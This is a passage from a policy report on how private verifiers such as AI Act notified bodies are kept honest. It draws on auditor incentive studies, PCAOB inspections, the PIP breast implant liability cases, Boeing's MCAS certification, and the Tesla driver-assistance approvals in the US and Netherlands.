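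Having someone else pay doesn't guarantee neutrality either. In an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), people paid by investors to rate companies leaned towards the rating that suited those investors. If the hospital paid for the audit of its triage system, the auditor might be freer to criticise the software but more reluctant to report that the hospital had put too few nurses on the night shift.

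### Can reputation keep auditors honest?

Auditors can reply that nobody would buy their reports if they became known for false ones. As *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes the argument for rating agencies, their business depends so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee could be worth losing it.

In the example of the notified body, the loss of reputation adds to the cost of being caught. With €150,000 at risk from an honest report and a 5% chance of discovery, a false pass becomes unprofitable if discovery would cost the body more than €3 million. A body with 100 clients, each paying €50,000 a year, has annual revenue of €5 million and could well lose €3 million if a scandal drove most of its clients away. A large certifier with a good name might therefore stay honest without back-checks, but a small one that depends on a few providers would not.

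Reputation had some value even in Gujarat. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by Pande and the other researchers behind the experiment, reports that a few auditors did good work under the old rules. They seemed to earn more, although the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The paper suggests that a good auditor's reputation protected certain clients from the regulator's scrutiny. That gives an auditor a reason to be accurate, but only if the regulator can tell which auditors are good.

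Well-informed readers can also adjust for an auditor's bias. Herpfer and Maturana found that banks charged more for loans where a downgrade would be costly, which suggests they did not fully trust the ratings. But the banks were more likely to sell these loans on, and the investors who bought them adjusted less. In the experiment on investor-paid ratings, bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

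The aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis is the best evidence against relying on reputation to keep auditors honest. The rating agencies S&P and Moody's faced more public criticism than most auditors ever will, settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities, and renewed their commitment to quality. Yet Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies became more willing to downgrade clients with a lot to lose, either after the crisis or after the settlements.

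A reputation for leniency can also help an auditor win clients when the audited company chooses its auditor. A driver with a faulty car wants a garage that will pass it, and a polluting factory wants a readable report with acceptable numbers. Duflo and colleagues, who describe this incentive, accept that auditors may behave better in a market with few competitors, but add that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated markets need regulatory oversight.

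The evidence therefore supports relying on reputation mainly where the people who use a report want it to be accurate, can detect errors fairly soon, and can take business away from the auditor. A bank lending its own money comes close to meeting these conditions, but a hospital buying a certified triage system does not, because it is slow to discover errors and the provider chooses the certifier.

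### Applying the evidence to human oversight

None of these studies involved AI, so applying them to human oversight is an inference, and it covers only systems that an outside verifier checks. Those verifiers could be more tempted to pass a bad system than the auditors in Gujarat were, because a false pass would be harder to prove.

Gujarat limited airborne particles to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so anyone with the right equipment could show that a plant exceeded the limit. Article 14 sets no such limit for human oversight. If nurses catch 60% of bad rankings, one notified body could call the oversight effective and another could refuse the certificate, without either falsifying anything. A back-check that confirmed the 60% would not prove the first body wrong. New York's garages used their discretion most where the test allowed more of it, so notified bodies may do the same.

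A pass mark in the harmonised standard would reduce that discretion, but might tempt auditors to report results just above it. If the standard required nurses to catch 80% of planted faults and nearly all of one body's results were between 80% and 85%, the authority could send the back-checkers to that body first. It would need many results to detect such a pattern, and some clustering would be innocent, because providers would improve their systems until they passed.

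Failures of oversight also tend to surface late, which weakens the deterrent effect of punishing a false pass. Suppose the notified body still has a 20% chance of discovery, but discovery would come only after eight years. If the body discounts future money at 10% a year, losing €1 million then is like losing about €470,000 today, so the expected cost of a false pass is about €93,000. The fees at risk over the next five years, discounted at the same rate, are worth about €114,000. The false pass is therefore profitable again, even with back-checks that would have kept the body honest if discovery were immediate. A back-check within weeks deters false passes much better than a review after patients have died.

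Back-checks are also harder to do on people than on chimneys. Measuring a chimney's emissions again doesn't change them, but nurses learn from a test and may do better the second time, which could make an inflated first score look accurate. The back-checker should therefore plant new faults and choose different nurses from the same rota without the provider's help.

Chance can also explain a difference between the auditor's result and the back-checker's. Suppose an auditor reports that nurses caught 18 of 30 planted faults, but they catch 15 of 30 in the back-checker's test. The gap is ten percentage points, and with tests this small, chance is a plausible explanation for any gap below about 25 points. One back-check could therefore expose only a large exaggeration.

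The pattern is clearer over many cases. If an auditor's scores averaged ten points higher than the back-checks across 20 hospitals, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, provided errors at different hospitals were independent. Gujarat also based auditors' accuracy pay on averages across several pollutants. A notifying authority could use the average gap to decide which notified bodies need closer supervision, without proving that any single certificate was false.

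Random assignment would be easier to copy if the law allowed it, but the AI Act normally lets the provider choose its notified body. Article 75(1e) puts the Commission in charge for a few systems, though the provider still pays the notified body directly. Hospitals that buy triage systems could go further by contract and require each provider to pay into a common fund. The hospitals could then draw a third-party auditor at random, so that the provider has no say in who tests its claim, and give the auditor access to their wards.

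With only two or three qualified auditors, choosing one at random would add little independence, and the auditor that knew the product best might not get the job. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. Auditors would need that time with a complex AI system.

The fee would also have to cover a test with nurses, not just a reading of the provider's file. In Gujarat, fees below the cost of the measurements were an early sign that auditors were not taking all of them. An authority could look for the same sign by comparing a notified body's fee for assessing human oversight with the cost of testing the overseers.

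## Do supervision and liability keep private verifiers honest?

Supervision can push private verifiers to do better work, but only if the supervisor is independent and well staffed. Liability works much more slowly. French courts have made the German certifier TÜV Rheinland pay women who received breast implants made by PIP, but almost two decades after an audit that should have exposed the company's fraud. The AI Act lets public authorities investigate notified bodies and withdraw their designation, and it requires the bodies to carry insurance. It doesn't set how often anyone must inspect their work, and the AI provider normally still chooses and pays the body.

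### How the United States inspects company auditors

American companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, much as AI providers choose and pay notified bodies. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, Congress kept that arrangement but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, oversees the PCAOB, appoints its board and approves its budget.

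The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Its report on one of the largest firms, PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), shows how an inspection works:

1. *Selection.* Inspectors picked 64 audits. They chose 48 mainly because the accounts seemed more likely to contain a serious error, 12 at random, and 4 for a team that studies particular topics, such as work that the firm sends to offshore centres.
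2. *Review.* They examined part of each audit, usually the most complex or risky areas.
3. *Findings.* The most serious kind, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed.
4. *Publication.* The firm can respond to a draft before the PCAOB publishes the report. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay secret if it fixes the problems within 12 months.

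A deficiency doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The inspectors have the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures, but no direct access to the company's managers or books. A notifying authority could review certificates for human oversight in the same way, by checking whether the notified body's file supports its conclusion. This would expose a body that certified the triage system after only reading about its override button, but finding out whether the nurses catch bad rankings would require a back-check.

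The KPMG report also shows how much the result depends on which audits the inspectors choose:

| KPMG audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for risk | 11 of 43 | 12 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Chosen at random or by the topic team | 4 of 15 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| All inspected audits | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |

The overall rate probably overstates how many of KPMG's audits are deficient, because inspectors target audits that are likely to have problems. The random audits are a fairer sample, but there are too few of them for a precise estimate. Even with no deficiencies among 12 random audits, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 22%. An authority that wanted both to catch bad certificates and to estimate how common they are would need a larger random sample.

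### Whether the falling numbers mean better audits

The four largest audit firms (the Big Four) appear to have improved a great deal. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 26% of their inspected audits in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives 2025 rates of 5% each for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

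George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026), he notes that EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year, and estimates a 1 in 6,000 chance of that happening through random variation. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff.

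Kramer also points to the dates on the reports. All four had the same date a year earlier, but this time the reports on KPMG and Deloitte were dated in May, PwC's in June and EY's in late July. Firms can ask the board to change a draft and then ask the SEC to review the final version, so he thinks one or more firms may have had findings removed. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and neither body has said whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

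Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a change in which audits the inspectors chose, and the PCAOB warns that its results may not be comparable from year to year. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters, so 8% is less unusual than it looks next to the figures since 2022. Still, outsiders can't tell whether the auditors improved or the inspectors became more lenient. If a notifying authority reported fewer and fewer faults in its notified bodies, outsiders would have the same doubt unless someone independent rechecked some of the files.

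Deficiency rates also don't show how good audits would have been without inspections. In 2024, the rate was 26% for the six largest firms, which the PCAOB inspects every year, and 39% for all inspected firms. Annual inspections could explain the difference, but large firms also have more money and specialists. A third of the inspected audits by BDO and Grant Thornton were deficient, even though the PCAOB inspects both firms every year. A better test would compare similar audits that inspectors can and cannot examine, or the same firm's audits before and after its first inspection.

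The PCAOB keeps its powers to inspect, publish and punish, but has been using some of them less. In 2025, the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases that year, down from 51, and its fines halved to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). The SEC approved a 2026 budget 9.4% smaller than the previous year's (Law360, *SEC Approves Cuts To PCAOB Budget, Board Member Salaries*). The board wants $350 million for 2027, which the SEC has yet to approve (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

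The PCAOB is also changing what it inspects. In *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, a board member promises more focus on firms' quality control systems. Yet in June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Inspecting procedures is cheaper than inspecting individual audits, but a firm with good procedures can still do bad audits.

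### What a notified body owes patients

Courts can also order a careless verifier to pay damages. PIP was insolvent, so many of its victims sued TÜV Rheinland. One was Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012 on medical advice. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, she claimed €40,000 for pain and suffering and argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV Rheinland that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

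In February 2017, the EU court ruled that device law gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine manufacturers' business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also ruled that notified bodies could be liable to patients, under conditions set by national law (Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* (2017) summarises the judgment).

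Under this rule, a notified body that looks less closely will find fewer of the warning signs that oblige it to look further. If it never tests a hospital's nurses, for example, it may never learn that they miss half of the bad rankings.

### How German and French courts applied the rule

The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017 (*Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie*, 2017). Three years later, the court was more open to a claim by a health insurer seeking about €50,000 for operations on 26 women.

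That ruling, *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020), rejected any claim based on the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland to get its products onto the market, not to protect patients, and the patients never saw the certifier's work. But the court held that the German law on device certification was meant to protect patients, so a notified body that broke it could owe them damages. It sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg, which had dismissed the claim without examining whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless.

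French courts did examine that question, and at first they disagreed:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV Rheinland is liable |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | It is not liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | Annuls the 2015 decision and sends the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence, in another case | It is liable |
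| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | It is liable, but many of the claims fail |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirms that it was negligent, but partly annuls the Aix decision of 2021 |

CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* (2014) reports that the Toulon court thought an unannounced visit would certainly have uncovered the unapproved gel. PIP's purchasing records later became the most important evidence. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) recounts that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 of the implants that should have contained it. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited that November and acknowledged checking the purchasing department. The court called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

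The court annulled part of the Aix decision because its dates contradicted each other. The Aix court had blamed the certifier for implants from April 2001 onwards, although PIP began using the unapproved gel in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed in November 2004. The annulment could rule out claims over implants sold before the audit.

TÜV Rheinland had serious arguments. Its statement, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, says that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products, and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. In court, TÜV Rheinland added that comparing gel purchases with production was complicated because PIP bought many raw materials for several kinds of implant and might have used up old stock. That is a good explanation for missing a small gap, but a less convincing one for missing a year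 with no gel purchases.

By 2024, French law was fairly settled that the certifier could be liable, and the Cour de cassation ruled so twice more that year (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). In January, a court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them British (Implant Register, *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant*, 2024). The average of about €16,500 each was nearly the same as the Aix court had awarded to 13 women a year earlier (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). TÜV Rheinland's lawyer recommended an appeal.

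### How well liability deters carelessness

These payments came 19 years after the audit of November 2004. For a certifier that discounts future money at 10% a year, €10 million in 2024 was worth only about €1.6 million at the time of the audit, when more thorough checks would have helped. But the total bill could be far larger. One lawyer alone represented 20,000 women, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. If all of them won the average award in Aix, TÜV Rheinland would owe about €330 million. A certifier that took even a small chance of such a bill seriously would have good reason to make more thorough checks, such as comparing invoices.

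A patient harmed by a failure of human oversight would have a harder case than PIP's victims, who could point to a year in which the company bought no gel. To win against the notified body, the patient would probably have to show that the body broke a duty, that a proper test would have revealed the problem, and that the provider would then have fixed it or lost the certificate. But the nurses' misses may leave no record, and under the AI Act the notified body decides whether it needs to test the nurses.

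TÜV Rheinland's main defence would therefore be stronger here, because a body that read the provider's file and followed Annex VII could say that it did what the law required. If a harmonised standard called for a seeded-error test, skipping the test would be much easier to prove. It is also uncertain whether German courts would treat the AI Act, like device law, as a law that protects patients.

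Victims may also have less reason to sue the verifier when the provider can afford to compensate them. The reinsurer Gen Re suggests that PIP's patients turned to TÜV Rheinland partly because PIP had too little liability insurance. A patient harmed by a wealthy provider's triage system could sue the provider or the hospital instead, so the notified body might never have to defend its certificate.

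### What the AI Act adopts and leaves out

The Act's rules on notified bodies, in the version reproduced by Osborne Clarke, cover much of what went wrong with PIP, but they leave out most of what worked in Gujarat:

| Remedy | What Articles 28 to 37 provide |
|---|---|
| Independence | No role in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems, and documented procedures to protect impartiality |
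| Competence | Enough permanent staff with experience of the relevant AI, data and legal requirements |
| Liability | "Appropriate" insurance, unless the state takes on the liability; no minimum sum and no rule on patients' claims |
| Inspection of the body's work | Monitoring by the notifying authority, which can demand any file; no set frequency or sample size |
| Published findings | A public list of notified bodies and what they may assess, but no inspection reports |
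| Sanctions | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal of the designation |
| Random assignment, pooled fees, back-checks | None |

Neither the designation codes nor the competence rule in Article 31 expressly requires a notified body to have anyone who has run an experiment with human participants. The body could hire a university laboratory to run one, but Article 33 allows subcontracting only if the provider agrees. A provider that feared the result could refuse, and the body would then have to run the experiment itself, do without it or withhold the certificate.

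Article 33 of the Act is stronger on responsibility for delegated work. PIP's auditors worked for TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary, which was not a notified body, and the Toulon court criticised this arrangement. Under the Act, subcontractors and subsidiaries must meet the same requirements as the notified body, which takes full responsibility for their work and must keep records of it available to the notifying authority for five years.

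Article 36 provides the main sanctions. If a notifying authority has sufficient reason to think a body is failing in its duties, the authority must investigate without delay. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation. It must also assess the effect on existing certificates, and require the body to suspend or withdraw any it should not have issued. The body must tell its providers about the sanction within ten days, but the article doesn't require anyone to tell the hospitals that use their products.

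The weak point is how an authority would come to have "sufficient reason". The PCAOB reviews audit files every year, whether or not anyone has complained. A notifying authority could do the same, because Article 34 entitles it to all relevant documents, including the provider's, but it could also wait for a scandal before reviewing them.

Article 37 offers some protection against a lenient national authority. The European Commission must investigate, where necessary, if there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. If it finds that the body doesn't meet the requirements, it asks the member state to act. If the state doesn't, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself. The American system has no second supervisor to step in if the SEC wants the PCAOB to go easy on auditors. But the Commission needs a reason for doubt, and there are no public inspection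 reports to provide one.

### Whether stricter rules drive verifiers away

The usual objection to both remedies is that private bodies will leave the market. In 2014, the law firm CMS predicted that the Toulon ruling would raise insurance costs, slow certification and make it more expensive. After the French reversal of 2018, the law firm Jones Day warned in *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) that liability would put more strain on a system already short of notified bodies.

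Supervision reduced the number of notified bodies. Yeo (2015), in *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out*, reports that the number working under the main device directive fell from 73 to 63 in a year. In Switzerland, which applied similar rules, it fell from five to three. The director of Team-NB gave three reasons for the departures: bodies could not meet the new rules, they left after an official audit, or they merged. She expected the remaining bodies to be less open to criticism. Some of the departures were therefore an intended result of the reform, although manufacturers later faced long waits.

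Liability was not among her reasons. Dozens of bodies also sought authorisation under the newer device regulation while French courts were confirming TÜV Rheinland's liability. This is weak evidence, because fear of lawsuits may still have kept other bodies out or raised fees.

AI certification is more vulnerable because it is starting with so few notified bodies. After a withdrawal under Article 36, existing certificates stay valid for nine months only if the national authority confirms that there is no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for the systems. If no other body is qualified, withdrawing one body's designation could force every provider that body had certified off the market. An authority would hesitate to do that, and the body would know it. Until the body has competitors, suspending it from new work or restricting it to the systems it can assess properly would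 be a more credible threat.

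## How have claims that a person will step in been checked in aircraft, cars and automated decisions?

Regulators have approved aircraft and cars on the assumption that a pilot or driver would step in when the automation failed, and often only crashes have shown that people did not. Better tests could have exposed some of these failures earlier. For example, Boeing's simulator test for the 737 MAX left out the alarms that the real fault set off. In disputes over automated decisions about workers, courts and data protection authorities have examined companies' records after the harm was done, and have found that some of the human involvement was symbolic. The official verifiers in all these cases were public bodies, so public status alone did not guarantee a good check.

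### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle. A false reading from one sensor could trigger it. Boeing claimed that pilots would notice the unwanted movement and correct it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not certify aircraft, examined how Boeing had supported that claim. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing made about such failures:

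- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column.
- They would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

On this basis, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training were, so a wrong assumption about pilots could weaken all three.

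Boeing tested the claim by having pilots in an engineering simulator respond while the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, moved as it would in a real activation. The pilots could see a wheel in the cockpit turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. But Boeing did not simulate a sensor fault that could trigger the movement. In a real flight, a false reading from the sensor also makes the control column shake and brings up warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to study the response to MCAS, whatever had triggered it.

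The simulation was thus a seeded-error test whose fault was easier to recognise than the real one. Boeing repeated the evaluation after deciding in 2016 to extend MCAS to lower speeds, and kept the same rating. A verifier should repeat a test after a change, but this does not help if the test leaves out the same difficulty each time.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both times, false sensor readings set off the MCAS software and several alarms. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully counter its last few commands. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the motor that MCAS used, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance, and the flight data suggest the motor was back on shortly before the final dive.

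A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft one flight earlier. They countered MCAS several times, then switched off the motor. When they turned it back on, the problem returned, and they switched it off again and left it off. They landed safely, so pilots could sometimes save the aircraft. But according to the NTSB, the crews on all three flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

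An earlier warning came in 2012, when a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives. This was a good reason to test more pilots under realistic conditions, although one slow response cannot establish how often pilots would fail.

### Boeing employees as the regulator's inspectors

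The official verifier was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Manufacturers carry out the safety assessments, and the FAA reviews and accepts them. The FAA also lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. These employees depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and careers, so they are tied to it more closely than a notified body is to a client that pays it a fee.

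After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and other aviation authorities to review the certification. This panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did the delegated work, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). It also found that the FAA's involvement was too limited and that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge the work Boeing proposed to do. Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel also found Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators.

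It is hard to tell which of these failings mattered most. More independent FAA specialists with full information might have asked for a better simulation, or they might have accepted the existing one, because the FAA's guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately. In a 2002 joint study, the FAA and industry warned that there were no methods for evaluating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB was still asking the FAA to develop validated methods and make them part of certification.

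The NTSB also asked the FAA to require that manufacturers consider every alarm that could accompany a failure. A hospital applying this to its triage system would test nurses while the telephone rings, patients complain and another screen shows a warning, if these are likely when the ranking fails.

In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegation through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act gave the FAA control over who may do delegated work at large manufacturers and prohibited interference with those workers. It also restricted the delegation of decisions on critical features until the FAA has validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. This restriction comes closest to addressing the cause of the MCAS error, because it requires the regulator to examine the claim about pilots.

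The FAA still delegates some checks to manufacturers. In September 2025, it allowed Boeing to resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. These certificates concern the condition of each aircraft, not how pilots will react to a fault. But the arrangement lets the FAA compare Boeing's work with similar cases checked by its own staff, which it could not do with MCAS.

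### Tesla Autopilot and the attentive driver

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are in use. Tesla's Autopilot can keep a car in its lane and at a distance from other vehicles. Tesla tells owners they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to the Associated Press (2024). The driver oversees the system, and the car's warnings are supposed to keep the driver attentive.

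The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, checked whether Tesla drivers stepped in when needed. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes an investigation that combined crash analysis, human factors research and vehicle evaluations. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault, which left 467. In 211 of these, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

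These figures show that many drivers were not overseeing the car effectively before a crash. They do not show what share of Autopilot's errors drivers miss, because they leave out cases where the driver braked in time to avoid a crash. To estimate how well drivers oversee the system, a regulator would also need records of their interventions and the distance driven.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled nearly every car it had sold in the United States. It conceded in its filing, quoted in NHTSA (2024), that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. Tesla did not recall the cars in Europe, according to *Tesla's US safety recall highlights concerns over Level 2 assistance systems* (2023), an article from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation.

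In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether Tesla's recall update to Autopilot was good enough. Updated cars had been involved in at least 20 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA also compared cars with and without the update while the camera was obscured, and found no difference in when the warnings began. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*.

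The test with the obscured camera is stronger evidence than the 20 crashes. Nobody can tell whether 20 is an improvement without knowing how far the updated cars had travelled. The camera test compared the same function before and after the update, and Tesla or NHTSA could have run it before the update went out because it did not depend on crashes. But it covered only one condition, so it did not show that the update was useless in others.

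NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had received the remedy by January 2026. That 98.8% completion rate is excellent for a recall, but it measures only installation and is not evidence that drivers pay more attention.

The American system still relies on checks after release. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. They have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody in the car can take over in the usual way. Tesla had certified the cars itself, and NHTSA began examining that certification on the day the service started, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

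### How the Dutch authority assessed Tesla's system

In the European Union, a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, under vehicle law rather than the AI Act's procedures for notified bodies. On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved a more advanced Tesla system for use in the Netherlands. Tesla then called it Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving.

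Tesla's system takes over many driving tasks in cities and on rural roads, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel. Existing rules did not fully allow this, so Tesla needed an exemption. To get one, an applicant has to show that the new technology is at least as safe as the current rules require, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom.

According to the RDW, sensors in the car check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives warnings. If the driver still seems inattentive, the car temporarily disables the system.

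The RDW did far more than read Tesla's file. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it spent more than 18 months on the assessment, which included:

- more than 1,000 test runs of its own, with its own equipment;
- over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, in heavy traffic and extreme weather;
- data from 1.8 million kilometres that cars had driven in Europe with the system;
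- a comparison with recent Teslas without the system;
- a check of how Tesla had collected its data, and an independent review of its statistics.

This is much better access than the FAA used for MCAS. However, the RDW's explanation leaves out how quickly drivers took over, how many of the system's errors they caught, and how many ordinary drivers took part. A test with professional drivers who know they are evaluating the car could show that the warnings work, but it would be weak evidence of how someone would respond while commuting home after a month of uneventful trips.

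In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council asked the RDW to publish data on how well the monitoring works, how driving without hands on the wheel affects reaction times, and whether the car notices a phone in the driver's hand. It also asked how the RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. The RDW's explanation in June did not answer these questions. The RDW noted that it cannot always disclose commercially sensitive information from manufacturers, so the evidence may exist, but outsiders cannot judge it.

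The RDW's wording also became more cautious. In April it wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than" other driver assistance systems. By June the wording was "at least as safe as". The change may be due to translation, but the two claims need different evidence.

The RDW pointed to experience on the road as well. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is reassuring about frequent failures but not about rare ones. Suppose that ordinary driving leads to one fatal crash every 200 million kilometres and that the system doubles the risk. The expected number of fatal crashes in 24 million kilometres would be 0.24, and the chance of seeing none would be:

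e^(−0.24) ≈ 79%

The average is also only about 600 kilometres per car, so drivers who become less alert as they learn to trust a system might not have done so yet. The RDW partly addresses this by requiring Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

### What other governments and investigators added

At least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote for the approval for it to cover the whole EU. This gives other governments a reason to look critically at the Dutch decision. France was concerned about speed and driver monitoring, and announced in September that it would run its own tests, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

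Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened its monitoring of drivers and dropped the name Full Self-Driving, which critics thought misleading. Drivers can now set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. The RDW approved the changes on 3 November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Attention warnings now come earlier, and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

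A second set of public reviewers thus obtained stricter safeguards for a product that the first had already approved. A single approval, valid everywhere at once, would not have brought this benefit. The RDW was not necessarily careless, since governments can disagree about acceptable risk, and drivers do not necessarily catch more errors now.

The vote is due on 15 December 2026, and France announced on 4 December that it would support approval. According to Jakobi, twelve member states had recognised the Dutch decision by then, and the national approvals will lapse after six months if the proposal fails.

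Carmakers can choose which national authority to apply to, just as companies can choose a notified body, and the authorities charge for their work. Even public verifiers may therefore compete by being lenient. The vote limits this for exemptions such as Tesla's, but ordinary type approvals are valid across the EU without a vote.

Checks after approval may be weaker. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, was asked in July who would analyse monitoring data from other countries that adopt the Tesla approval. It answered that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). The ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* notes that the EU has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board for road crashes.

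In March 2026 the NTSB concluded an investigation into two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, which several European countries already allow on motorways. It found that drivers' overreliance on the system had contributed to the crashes. The finding does not show how common overreliance is, but a short test before approval could easily miss this kind of failure.

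NHTSA also still had two open investigations into the American version of Tesla's system in June 2026, according to the ETSC. One concerns cars running red lights, and the other a failure to warn drivers when the cameras' view is impaired. The RDW says that the American and European software are not comparable. If so, neither the American investigations nor American mileage can show how safe the European version is.

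### When a company says that a person decided

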